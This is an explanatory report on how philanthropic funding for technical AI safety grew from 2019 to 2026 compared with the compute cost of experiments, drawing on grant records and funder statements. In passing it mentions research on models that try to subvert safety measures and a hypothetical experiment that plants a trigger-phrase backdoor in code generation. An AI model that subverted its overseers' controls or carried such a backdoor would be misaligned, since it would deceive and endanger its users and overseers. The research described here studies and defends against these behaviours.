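# Philanthropic funding for technical AI safety and the rising cost of experiments, 2019 to 2026

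## What is being compared: safety grants and the compute an experiment needs

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. Some researchers look for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Others study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, or design ways to use a model safely even if it works against the people in charge of it. The term excludes policy, governance and advocacy, although many of the same funders pay for them.

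Much technical AI safety research involves experiments on AI models, which use computing power, or compute. Foundations and individual donors often pay for the compute used by researchers outside the AI companies. Grants have grown since 2019, as has the compute used for frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Whether donors' money now pays for more or fewer experiments depends on how fast each has grown and which experiments are counted.

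### Who pays for the research

AI companies employ their own safety teams, which use the companies' models and chips. Some companies also support outside researchers. The chip maker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from the public grantmaking platform Manifund. Governments also provide funding. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million with corporate and philanthropic backers. In the US, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

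Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of technical AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, includes the safety of AI models in the aims of its "AI resilience" programme. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic work.

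Several smaller funders also contribute. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools donations for safety and governance work in Europe and Asia. The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants from 2017 until August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

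This money has funded a wide range of activities. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists, among other things, Redwood Research's work on keeping control of models that try to subvert safety measures, Cybench, a benchmark for hacking ability, tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, and scholarships and courses. A grant "for AI safety" may therefore involve a great deal of compute or almost none.

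### Compute and how to count it

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, which takes a great deal of compute. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Using the model after training is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of tokens in a job largely determines its cost.

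The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers quote the speed of their hardware in FLOP per second. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many such operations in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. It is a natural unit for billing but a poor one for comparing compute across years, because a newer GPU does far more operations in an hour than an older one.

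Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives two ways to arrive at FLOP. One counts operations. Reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about three times as much, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

with a further multiplication if the model goes through the data more than once. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.) Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would thus take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and merely running it over the same text about 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

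The other way to estimate compute is to multiply chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the job achieves, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. Epoch AI's worked example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. Training it took roughly 2,500 days of GPU time on V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.35 × 10¹⁷ per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the small fine-tuning job above would take about a day and a half on one V100.

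### Five kinds of experiment

An API lets a researcher send prompts to a model that runs on its provider's machines, and the provider charges by the token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of tokens by the price per token to calculate the cost of running standard tests on different models. The researcher controls the number of prompts and how often to repeat each one, but has less control over the length of the answers. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it replies, can cost less per token than an older model but more per question.

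*Fine-tuning an open-weight model.* Outsiders can download the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it. The formula with the 6 gives the compute for each variant the researcher tries. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training rewards the good ones, also requires inference to produce those attempts. A very large model needs many GPUs at once to fit in memory, even for a short job.

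*Interpretability*, the study of a model's inner workings, also usually requires access to the model's parameters. Recording a model's internal activity takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the same as processing text normally. Researchers often use more compute afterwards, when they train a second model to interpret the recordings or rerun the first model thousands of times, altering one component in each run.

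Some experiments train a model from scratch, for example to test whether a model that never saw certain documents lacks the dangerous knowledge in them. The researcher chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, and doubling both quadruples the compute. Building a leading system this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outside researchers use much smaller models and have to argue that their results also hold for larger ones.

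*Long agent runs.* An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. The model typically rereads the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps produces 100,000 tokens of history but requires the model to read about 5 million. A run twice as long requires about four times the reading. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the cost of rereading but does not eliminate it. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so one run per task is rarely enough.

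### Growth factors and the cost of an experiment

To compare a series of grants with a series of compute figures, it helps to reduce each to an annual growth factor, the number that multiplies the quantity in one year:

growth factor = (end / start)^(1 / years)

A rise from 10 to 80 over three years has an annual growth factor of 2, because doubling three times multiplies the starting value by eight. The formula uses only the first and last values, so one unusual year at either end can distort the result.

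Cost is compute divided by the amount of compute a dollar buys, the price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses this relation to turn FLOP into dollars, and for growth it gives

growth factor of cost = growth factor of compute / growth factor of price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth factors of 5 for the compute used to train frontier language models and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.4, close to the page's figure of 3.5 for training costs. However, chip prices are only a proxy for what a small nonprofit pays, because it usually rents GPUs by the hour, and the rental price includes the owner's electricity, maintenance and profit.

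It is harder to decide what to hold constant from year to year. Suppose a team trains an open-weight model to insert bugs into code whenever a certain phrase appears, then checks whether ordinary safety training removes the behavior. In the first year, the compute costs $10,000 and amounts to one ten-thousandth of that year's largest training run. The team could repeat the experiment later in three ways.

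In a *fixed-task experiment*, the team uses a model of the same capability and pays the new year's prices. It needs less compute because it can switch to a smaller, newer model that performs as well as the old one. In a *current-model experiment*, the team does the same number of runs but uses the newest model available. In a *proportional experiment*, the team uses the same fraction, one ten-thousandth, of the compute of the largest training run, whether it puts that compute into a bigger model, more data or more runs.

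The number of experiments that a budget covers is then

affordable experiments = funding × share spent on compute / cost per experiment

Suppose the team has $400,000 in the first year and spends a quarter of it on compute, which pays for ten experiments. Suppose also that its funding and the price-performance of compute both double every year. The compute growth factors in the table are invented too, to keep the division easy.

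| Measure | Yearly growth factor of compute needed | Cost per experiment, years 1, 2 and 3 | Affordable experiments, years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task | 0.5 | $10,000; $2,500; $625 | 10; 80; 640 |
| Current-model | 4 | $10,000; $20,000; $40,000 | 10; 10; 10 |
| Proportional | 6 | $10,000; $30,000; $90,000 | 10; 6.7; 4.4 |

Depending on how much compute its experiments need, the same team with the same grants can do far more, just as much, or less than half as much. Actual prices show a similar split. Gundlach and colleagues found that achieving a given test score gets cheaper over time, while running the newest models gets more expensive.

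The fixed-task measure suits work on lasting questions, such as whether a particular training method can remove a particular habit at all, but the results may stop holding for much more capable models. The current-model measure stays close to the systems people use, but which models count as "available" depends on the experiment. An outsider can query many frontier models but can fully retrain only open-weight ones, which have trailed the frontier by a few months to a year.

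The argument for the proportional measure is that when a safety method works at one ten-thousandth of frontier scale, it becomes harder to judge whether it will work at full scale as the gap widens. But many useful experiments never involve training at anything like frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameter count grows with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a training run a hundred times larger produces a model with about ten times the parameters, which needs about ten times the compute to read or write each token. Longer answers can close part of the gap between the tenfold and hundredfold increases, but the proportional measure will tend to overstate the rise in compute for an experiment that only queries models.

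The share of a budget spent on compute can also rise or fall. In its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for both larger compute budgets and higher salaries.

### Commitments and disbursements

Funding totals count either commitments or disbursements. A commitment is money a funder has promised, and it counts in full in the year of the promise. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out, and it counts in the year of payment. Statisticians of foreign aid have long distinguished between the two. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* notes that a commitment can take several years to disburse, and PARIS21's *Monitoring funding to statistics with reduced reporting lag*, a guide to tracking aid for national statistics, adds that donors never pay some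 commitments.

Multi-year grants are common in AI safety. Coefficient Giving gives two recent examples, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose compute figures appear above. Recipients often report total commitments too. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced over $30 million of "funding commitments" for 2025, alongside goals that run to 2028. Commitments can be much larger than the amount paid out so far. According to Manifund, by late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

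If commitments grow at a steady rate and the length of grants stays the same, disbursements grow at the same rate from a lower level. The growth rates differ when commitments or grant lengths change suddenly. For example, a funder that has long committed $30 million a year in three-year grants with equal annual payments also pays out $30 million a year. If it triples its commitments to $90 million a year, payments rise only to $50 million in the first year, a factor of about 1.7, and take two more years to reach $90 million. A switch to longer grants can raise commitments without raising spending. A funder that replaces a yearly $10 million grant with a single three-year grant of $30 million triples its commitments for that year, but the recipient has as much to spend each year as before.

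A three-year grant from 2026 will pay for some of its experiments at 2028 prices. On the invented figures in the table, a dollar spent two years later buys sixteen times as much of a fixed-task experiment, but one ninth as much of a proportional one.

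## Annual totals rebuilt from public grant records

Several large funders of AI safety publish lists of their grants, which outsiders have added up to estimate how much the field receives each year. The early estimates were rough. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, traced changes in funding from 2014 to 2017 and put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used the grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to estimate about $40 million for 2019. It counted only money from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave only a range, $10 million to $50 million.

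The first two figures are not directly comparable, because one estimates all spending and the other estimates money from a single community. Taken at face value, they imply that funding roughly doubled each year between 2017 and 2019. Ord's range for 2020 puts funding anywhere from three quarters below the 2019 estimate to a quarter above it.

### How McAleese built a yearly series

In 2023 Stephen McAleese compiled an annual series from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds, then updated it in January 2025 with the full data for 2024. The series covers grants aimed at risks from advanced AI, especially risks to humanity's survival, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. It includes a good deal of policy research, forecasting and training for newcomers, so it is much broader than technical AI safety.

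Some funds support several causes, so their AI share has to be estimated. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, also paid for work on pandemics. It granted $6.67 million in 2023, and McAleese judged that about two thirds of its grants concerned AI safety, which came to roughly $4.3 million.

The next problem was double counting, because funders give to each other. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund passed such money on in small grants. Adding up both databases would count those dollars twice, so McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund and kept the fund's own. For the same reason, McAleese included Lightspeed Grants in the total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), as Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of both. The Long-Term Future Fund has also received money from SFF, and McAleese doesn't mention correcting for that,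 so some overlap may remain.

The series measures commitments, so large multi-year grants make it jump about. To see the trend, McAleese smoothed it with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new year with the years before it:

smoothed total = 0.4 × this year's grants + 0.6 × last year's smoothed total

A one-off grant of $10 million raises the smoothed total by $4 million in its first year, $2.4 million in the second and $1.44 million in the third. An earlier version gave the current year a weight of 0.33, which spreads a grant over a longer period. Smoothing makes the chart easier to read, but it doesn't reproduce any grant's payment schedule.

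On average, funding in McAleese's chart rose by about $13 million a year. If funding rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth falls as the total gets larger. An extra $13 million is an increase of about a third on $40 million, but only about an eighth on $100 million. Adding seven such increases to the earliest estimate, $9 million for 2017, gives $100 million for 2024, which is fairly close to McAleese's detailed count of $111.2 million for that year.

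| Source of money | AI safety funding in 2024, McAleese's estimate |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| SFF | $13.2 million, out of $19.86 million for all causes |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million, out of $5.4 million for all causes |
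| AI Safety Fund | $3 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** |

Not all of this is philanthropy. The National Science Foundation is a government agency, OpenAI's grants came from the company, and the AI Safety Fund is a project of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Without these three lines, $88.3 million remains. However, Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024, so some of the agency's line is philanthropic money and may also be counted in the Open Philanthropy line.

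The series leaves out many smaller funds, most individual donors and most academic grants. It has no separate line for Longview Philanthropy, because McAleese considered it a smaller funder and thought much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. These omissions make the total too low, but they distort the growth rate only if the missing money grew at a different rate from the rest.

The totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this separately by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence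 Research Institute (MIRI), long known for mathematical theory, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. Compute may explain part of that difference, but so may offices, travel and events.

Annual totals can vary greatly depending on what they include. One of McAleese's readers projected $189 million for 2024, about $78 million more than McAleese later counted. The projection included $30 million for AI companies' safety work and $20 million for a UK government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's table. The reader also expected $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, far more than McAleese later estimated for either.

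### Why single years mislead

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that studies the security implications of AI and other technologies. This grant is larger than 80,000 Hours' $40 million estimate for the whole field that year, so the estimate can't include all of it. Counting the full grant in 2019 produces a spike that year and a slump in 2020. Spreading it evenly over the five years would add $11 million to each.

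A second problem is that the centre does policy work. Counting the full grant as AI safety funding inflates the 2019 total with money that didn't pay for technical research, which makes growth in technical funding since then look slower than it was.

Technical grants can also vary widely from year to year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy committed $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Donors also made large gifts of cryptocurrency that year, including about $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. McAleese counted both gifts under "other" but left out a much larger one, $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy has spent about half that much, $336 million, on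 AI safety since 2017. Including the gift would have made the 2021 total far larger than any other year's, although the institute has since spent only a small part of the money on research grants.

The FTX Future Fund had a similar effect on the 2022 total. The people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the fund in February, and it quickly became one of the largest in the field. It promised $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for alignment theory. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund closed.

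McAleese estimated that the FTX fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The estimate excludes later grants because the bankruptcy forced many recipients to return money they had received after 11 August. Even $32 million may be too high, since some recipients may never have received the money they were promised. The fund gave nothing in 2023. That loss was more than twice the field's average annual increase in funding, so a growth rate that starts or ends in 2022 reflects FTX's giving more than that of other donors.

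McAleese estimates that in 2023 the three main regular funders gave about $46 million (Open Philanthropy), $30 million (SFF) and $4.3 million (the Long-Term Future Fund), or $80.3 million together. In 2024 the same three gave $80.8 million. The total barely changed because Open Philanthropy's grants grew by more than a third while SFF's fell by more than half.

The Long-Term Future Fund hardly affects these totals, but it mattered to individuals and small groups, whom it paid to learn new skills, change careers or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund planned to give $8.4 million across all causes in 2024 but gave $5.4 million, which shows why planned giving is a poor substitute for actual grants in annual totals.

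### How much of the money is for technical research

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants give the best estimate of how much AI safety funding goes to technical research. An October 2024 analysis of its public database found $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. If McAleese's full-year total of $63.6 million is the right comparison, that is 44% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding. If technical grants had continued at the same rate through December, the share would have been about half.

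The same analysis classified 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million, as funding for evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. That left about $9 million for all other technical work. Evaluations usually involve running existing models, so grants for them are weak evidence of whether outside researchers can afford to train their own.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the database was incomplete because the year had two months left and the foundation had approved some large grants not yet listed on its website. The grantmaker agreed that evaluations had received much of the year's technical funding, but said that many of these grants came from a call for proposals on that subject. The 68% may therefore reflect that call more than a lasting preference for evaluations. The missing grants also make $28 million a minimum, and Coefficient Giving has since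 reported a higher total for 2024.

The 44% figure can't simply be applied to earlier years, because one large grant can shift the technical share. The Georgetown grant would have made it much lower in 2019, and a large commitment to a research group could have made it much higher in another year. The public records do show that totals for "AI safety" may be about twice the amount available for technical research, and that smaller amount has to cover compute as well as salaries and all other expenses.

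### The Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published the total of every grant round since it began, so its record is the easiest to follow from year to year. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Software combines their estimates into suggested grants, which the donor, usually Tallinn, can adjust. The totals up to 2024 in the table below are sums of the rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

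| Year | Rounds included | Total for all causes | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One, in the last quarter | $2.0 million | – |
| 2020 | Two | $5.4 million | 2.7 |
| 2021 | Two | $19.4 million | 3.6 |
| 2022 | Two | $18.1 million | 0.93 |
| 2023 | Two, with $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants | $42.3 million | 2.3 |
| 2024 | Main round of $19.9 million and a hardware round of $4.1 million | $24.0 million | 0.57 |
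| 2025 | One, with $9.7 million dependent on matching donations | $34.9 million | 1.5 |
| 2026 | Forecast for the main and theme rounds | $20–40 million | 0.6–1.1 |

Most of the growth came early. Funding grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 2020 to 2025, but by only 1.16 a year from 2021 to 2025. The 2019 figure is a poor starting point because it covers a single small round.

The 2023 peak partly reflects how grants were counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time that autumn, with similar applicants and Tallinn as the largest donor to both. SFF included the Lightspeed grants in its announcement at his request. Where both programmes had chosen the same recipient, SFF counted the overlapping amount once. Without Lightspeed, the 2023 total would be $32.7 million, and funding would have fallen by about a quarter in 2024 instead of nearly half.

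The 2024 hardware round supported "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips that could help enforce or verify rules about how the chips are used. McAleese's $13.2 million for that year comes from the main round's $19.86 million, so the series apparently omits the hardware round's $4.1 million. In 2024, SFF also began making some grants on its own initiative, through a committee that takes no applications. The round totals exclude these grants.

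In 2025 SFF began offering part of its recommended funding as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended, or 28%. The share was much higher for some technical groups. Matching pledges made up $719,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which studies weaknesses in AI models, and $428,000 of the $548,000 for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. But SFF had already paid out $6.15 million of the round's total through Speculation Grants, quick advances that applicants can receive before the evaluators finish. The table shows $34.9 million, $0.6 million more than the amount recommended, because some groups' advances were slightly larger than their final recommendations.

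*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of the 2025 round at 86% and biosecurity at 7%, with the rest going to causes such as longevity and forecasting. The AI share comes to about $29.5 million, close to McAleese's $30 million for 2023 and more than double the $13.2 million for 2024. These figures are only roughly comparable, because different people sorted the grants and a broad "AI" category can include projects that McAleese would have left out.

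Much of SFF's AI money in 2025 went to work other than technical research. The largest published recommendation, just over $2 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The AI Policy Institute came next with $1.6 million. Most grants in the round are for "general support", so a technical group can spend the money on salaries, rent or GPUs. The records therefore can't show how much of SFF's money goes to compute.

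The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. The main round, with results due in September, accounted for $14 million to $28 million of this. Three theme rounds, with results due by the end of November, were to share the remaining $6 million to $12 million. Their themes are climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The first two are open to projects that involve AI, but little of this money is likely to reach technical safety. The fund's overall total could therefore grow while its funding for AI falls.

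SFF's forecast for 2026 is probably low. SFF has given more than the top of its estimate in every round since the second half of 2022. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million but recommended $34.3 million, mainly because one panel with an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million recommended $14 million. The 2026 forecast is therefore better compared with the 2025 forecast than with the amount recommended in 2025. Between the two forecasts, the expected size of the main round rose by a factor of 1.4.

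### Growth from 2019 to 2024

The longest comparison for the whole field runs from 80,000 Hours' figure of $40 million in 2019 to McAleese's $111.2 million in 2024, an annual growth factor of 1.23. The later figure includes government and company programmes, while the earlier one covers only effective altruist money. Removing those programmes lowers the factor to 1.17, which is a better measure of philanthropy, though both totals still include policy work and neither is exact. If the true figure for 2019 was $30 million, this factor would be 1.24, and if it was $50 million, 1.12.

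The records contain no comparable figures for technical research alone in 2019 and 2024. Funding for it may have grown faster or slower than funding for AI safety as a whole, depending on how the technical share changed between those years. The table's rows for individual funders show how far a single funder can depart from the overall trend.

| What the figures cover | Earlier figure | Later figure | Annual growth factor |
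|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety, with government and company programmes in the later figure only | $40 million (2019) | $111.2 million (2024) | 1.23 |
| All AI safety, without those programmes | $40 million (2019) | $88.3 million (2024) | 1.17 |
| AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | $80.3 million (2023) | $80.8 million (2024) | 1.01 |
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety only | $46 million (2023) | $63.6 million (2024) | 1.38 |
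| SFF, AI safety only | $30 million (2023) | $13.2 million (2024) | 0.44 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, AI safety only | $4.3 million (2023) | $4 million (2024) | 0.93 |
| SFF, all causes, from its first round | $2.0 million (2019) | $24.0 million (2024) | 1.64 |
| SFF, all causes, from 2021 | $19.4 million (2021) | $24.0 million (2024) | 1.07 |
| Open Philanthropy, technical grants public by October 2024 | No comparable figure | $28 million (2024) | – |

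## What the funders say they have committed since 2024

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published its own totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training programmes, events and career support for newcomers. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments therefore grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and will grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026 if the forecast holds.

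The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2026 total comes to $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million, twice the monthly average for 2025. At that rate, commitments would have doubled again in 2026 even without the August surge.

A later announcement, from 30 November, concerns global health and gives no new total for AI, but it includes another example of a commitment well ahead of grants. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) says that Coefficient Giving had promised $1 billion for 2026 to projects recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. With a month of the year left, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of them, for $373.4 million.

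The foundation's totals probably mix promises with grants. It was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The GiveWell promise and the AI forecast would use up all of that, but the foundation had also given more than $150 million to biosecurity by September.

### Why the 2024 total exceeds the public records

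The $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 is 2.6 times the $63.6 million that McAleese found in its public grants for that year.

Part of it probably comes from how the foundation sorts its grants. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it put some AI fieldbuilding in a separate category, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a copy of one of the foundation's records, lists one such grant from January 2025, which gave about $1 million to a programme that trains engineers for technical safety work, after earlier support in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a much larger one, about $15.2 million for Longview's running costs. A total that includes only grants in the AI category will miss both.

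It isn't clear how many such grants McAleese missed, since the series includes some training programmes. The series also includes policy research, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention when describing its $168 million. If the foundation left policy out, the gap would be wider on a like-for-like basis.

Totals also depend on when the grants are counted. McAleese finished the 2024 count in January 2025, when some large grants may still have been missing from the website. Published amounts can change too. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy*, a list of its grants to that organisation, shows the October 2024 grant as $15,961,273, about 5% more than originally announced.

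The foundation never publishes some of its grants. Manifund counted 226 public AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, and noted that it didn't know how much the unpublished ones would add. That total is more than the foundation's own figure of $351 million for the same year, so the public records for 2025 can't have been missing most of the money. But Manifund's count isn't limited to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so the difference between the two figures isn't the size of the unpublished part.

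Even if the $168 million includes the whole Longview grant, that grant explains only $16 million, or 15%, of the 2024 gap. The public evidence isn't enough to divide the other $88 million between unpublished grants, late additions and differences in scope.

Joining the two outside counts into one series would be a mistake. It would show funding growing by a factor of 6.3, from McAleese's $63.6 million in 2024 to Manifund's $400 million in 2025, which is three times the growth factor in the foundation's own figures.

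### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for increasing its AI grants. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects this sooner than before because of rapid progress in model capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and the revenue growth of AI companies. The second is that many new donors may soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the foundation wants them to grow before that money arrives.

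The foundation's biosecurity grants also rose, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and more than doubled again in the first eight months or so of 2026. Reid attributes the faster giving overall mainly to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have long wanted to spend their money sooner. Some of the growth in AI grants might therefore have happened even if expectations about AI had not changed.

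Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone that year, with additional money from dozens of funders that Coefficient Giving advises (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). His estimate covers AI grantmaking in general.

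To move this much money, the foundation simplified its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter, and the foundation has dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, took six weeks.

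The grants have also become larger. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made in global catastrophic risks, an area that includes AI and biosecurity, date from 2026.

Even so, the foundation says that staff time is its main constraint. Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unused for another year. One reader doubted this, naming five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could use an extra $10 million well, and pointing out that SFF distributes millions with part-time recommenders who investigate for a month or two.

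Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. More money might do some good there, but less than the foundation requires. Or the organisation may be waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at its new plans. Muehlhauser also expected the new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than answering applications.

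If staff time limits how much funders can give, large multi-year grants are attractive because staff can award more money for each grant they investigate. Such grants also make it harder to tell from commitments how much researchers can spend in a given year.

### From commitments to yearly spending

Three recent grants from Coefficient Giving, the two-year grant to Redwood Research, the three-year grant to Epoch AI and a grant to Resolution, add up to about $298 million, or 30% of the $1 billion expected for 2026. Resolution's base grant is $108 million, and it can receive another $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving states a term for this grant in its announcement. The table below is therefore based on three assumptions: the Resolution grant lasts three years, the conditional money arrives in the second and third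 years, once Resolution has had time to hire, and each of the three grants is spent in equal yearly amounts.

| Grant | Commitment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $70 million | $35.0 million | $35.0 million | – |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | $22.7 million | $22.7 million | $22.7 million |
| Resolution, base | $108 million | $36.0 million | $36.0 million | $36.0 million |
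| Resolution, conditional | $52 million | – | $26.0 million | $26.0 million |
| **Total** | **$298 million** | **$93.7 million** | **$119.7 million** | **$84.7 million** |

The three organisations would spend less than a third of the commitment in the first year. If Resolution instead spent its full $160 million evenly over two years, the first-year total would be about $138 million, still less than half of the commitment. If Resolution never met the conditions, it would not receive $52 million of the headline figure.

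Smith reports that Redwood had already received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The new money may add to that grant or partly replace it, and the difference to Redwood's yearly budget would be large. Epoch AI's new grant is more than double the foundation's support over the previous four years, so that support came to less than $34 million, or $8.5 million a year. Because the new grant covers a shorter period, yearly support grows by more than the totals suggest, to $22.7 million, at least 2.7 times as much as before.

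Applying the same calculation to the foundation's whole portfolio requires an average grant length, which the foundation doesn't publish. Most grants under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, were to last one or two years. A technical grant of $412,500 to a Canadian team runs for two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for grants up to 2025, though the large grants of 2026 may run somewhat longer.

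| Assumed length of grants | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $351 million | $1,000 million | 2.8 |
| Two years | $260 million | $676 million | 2.6 |
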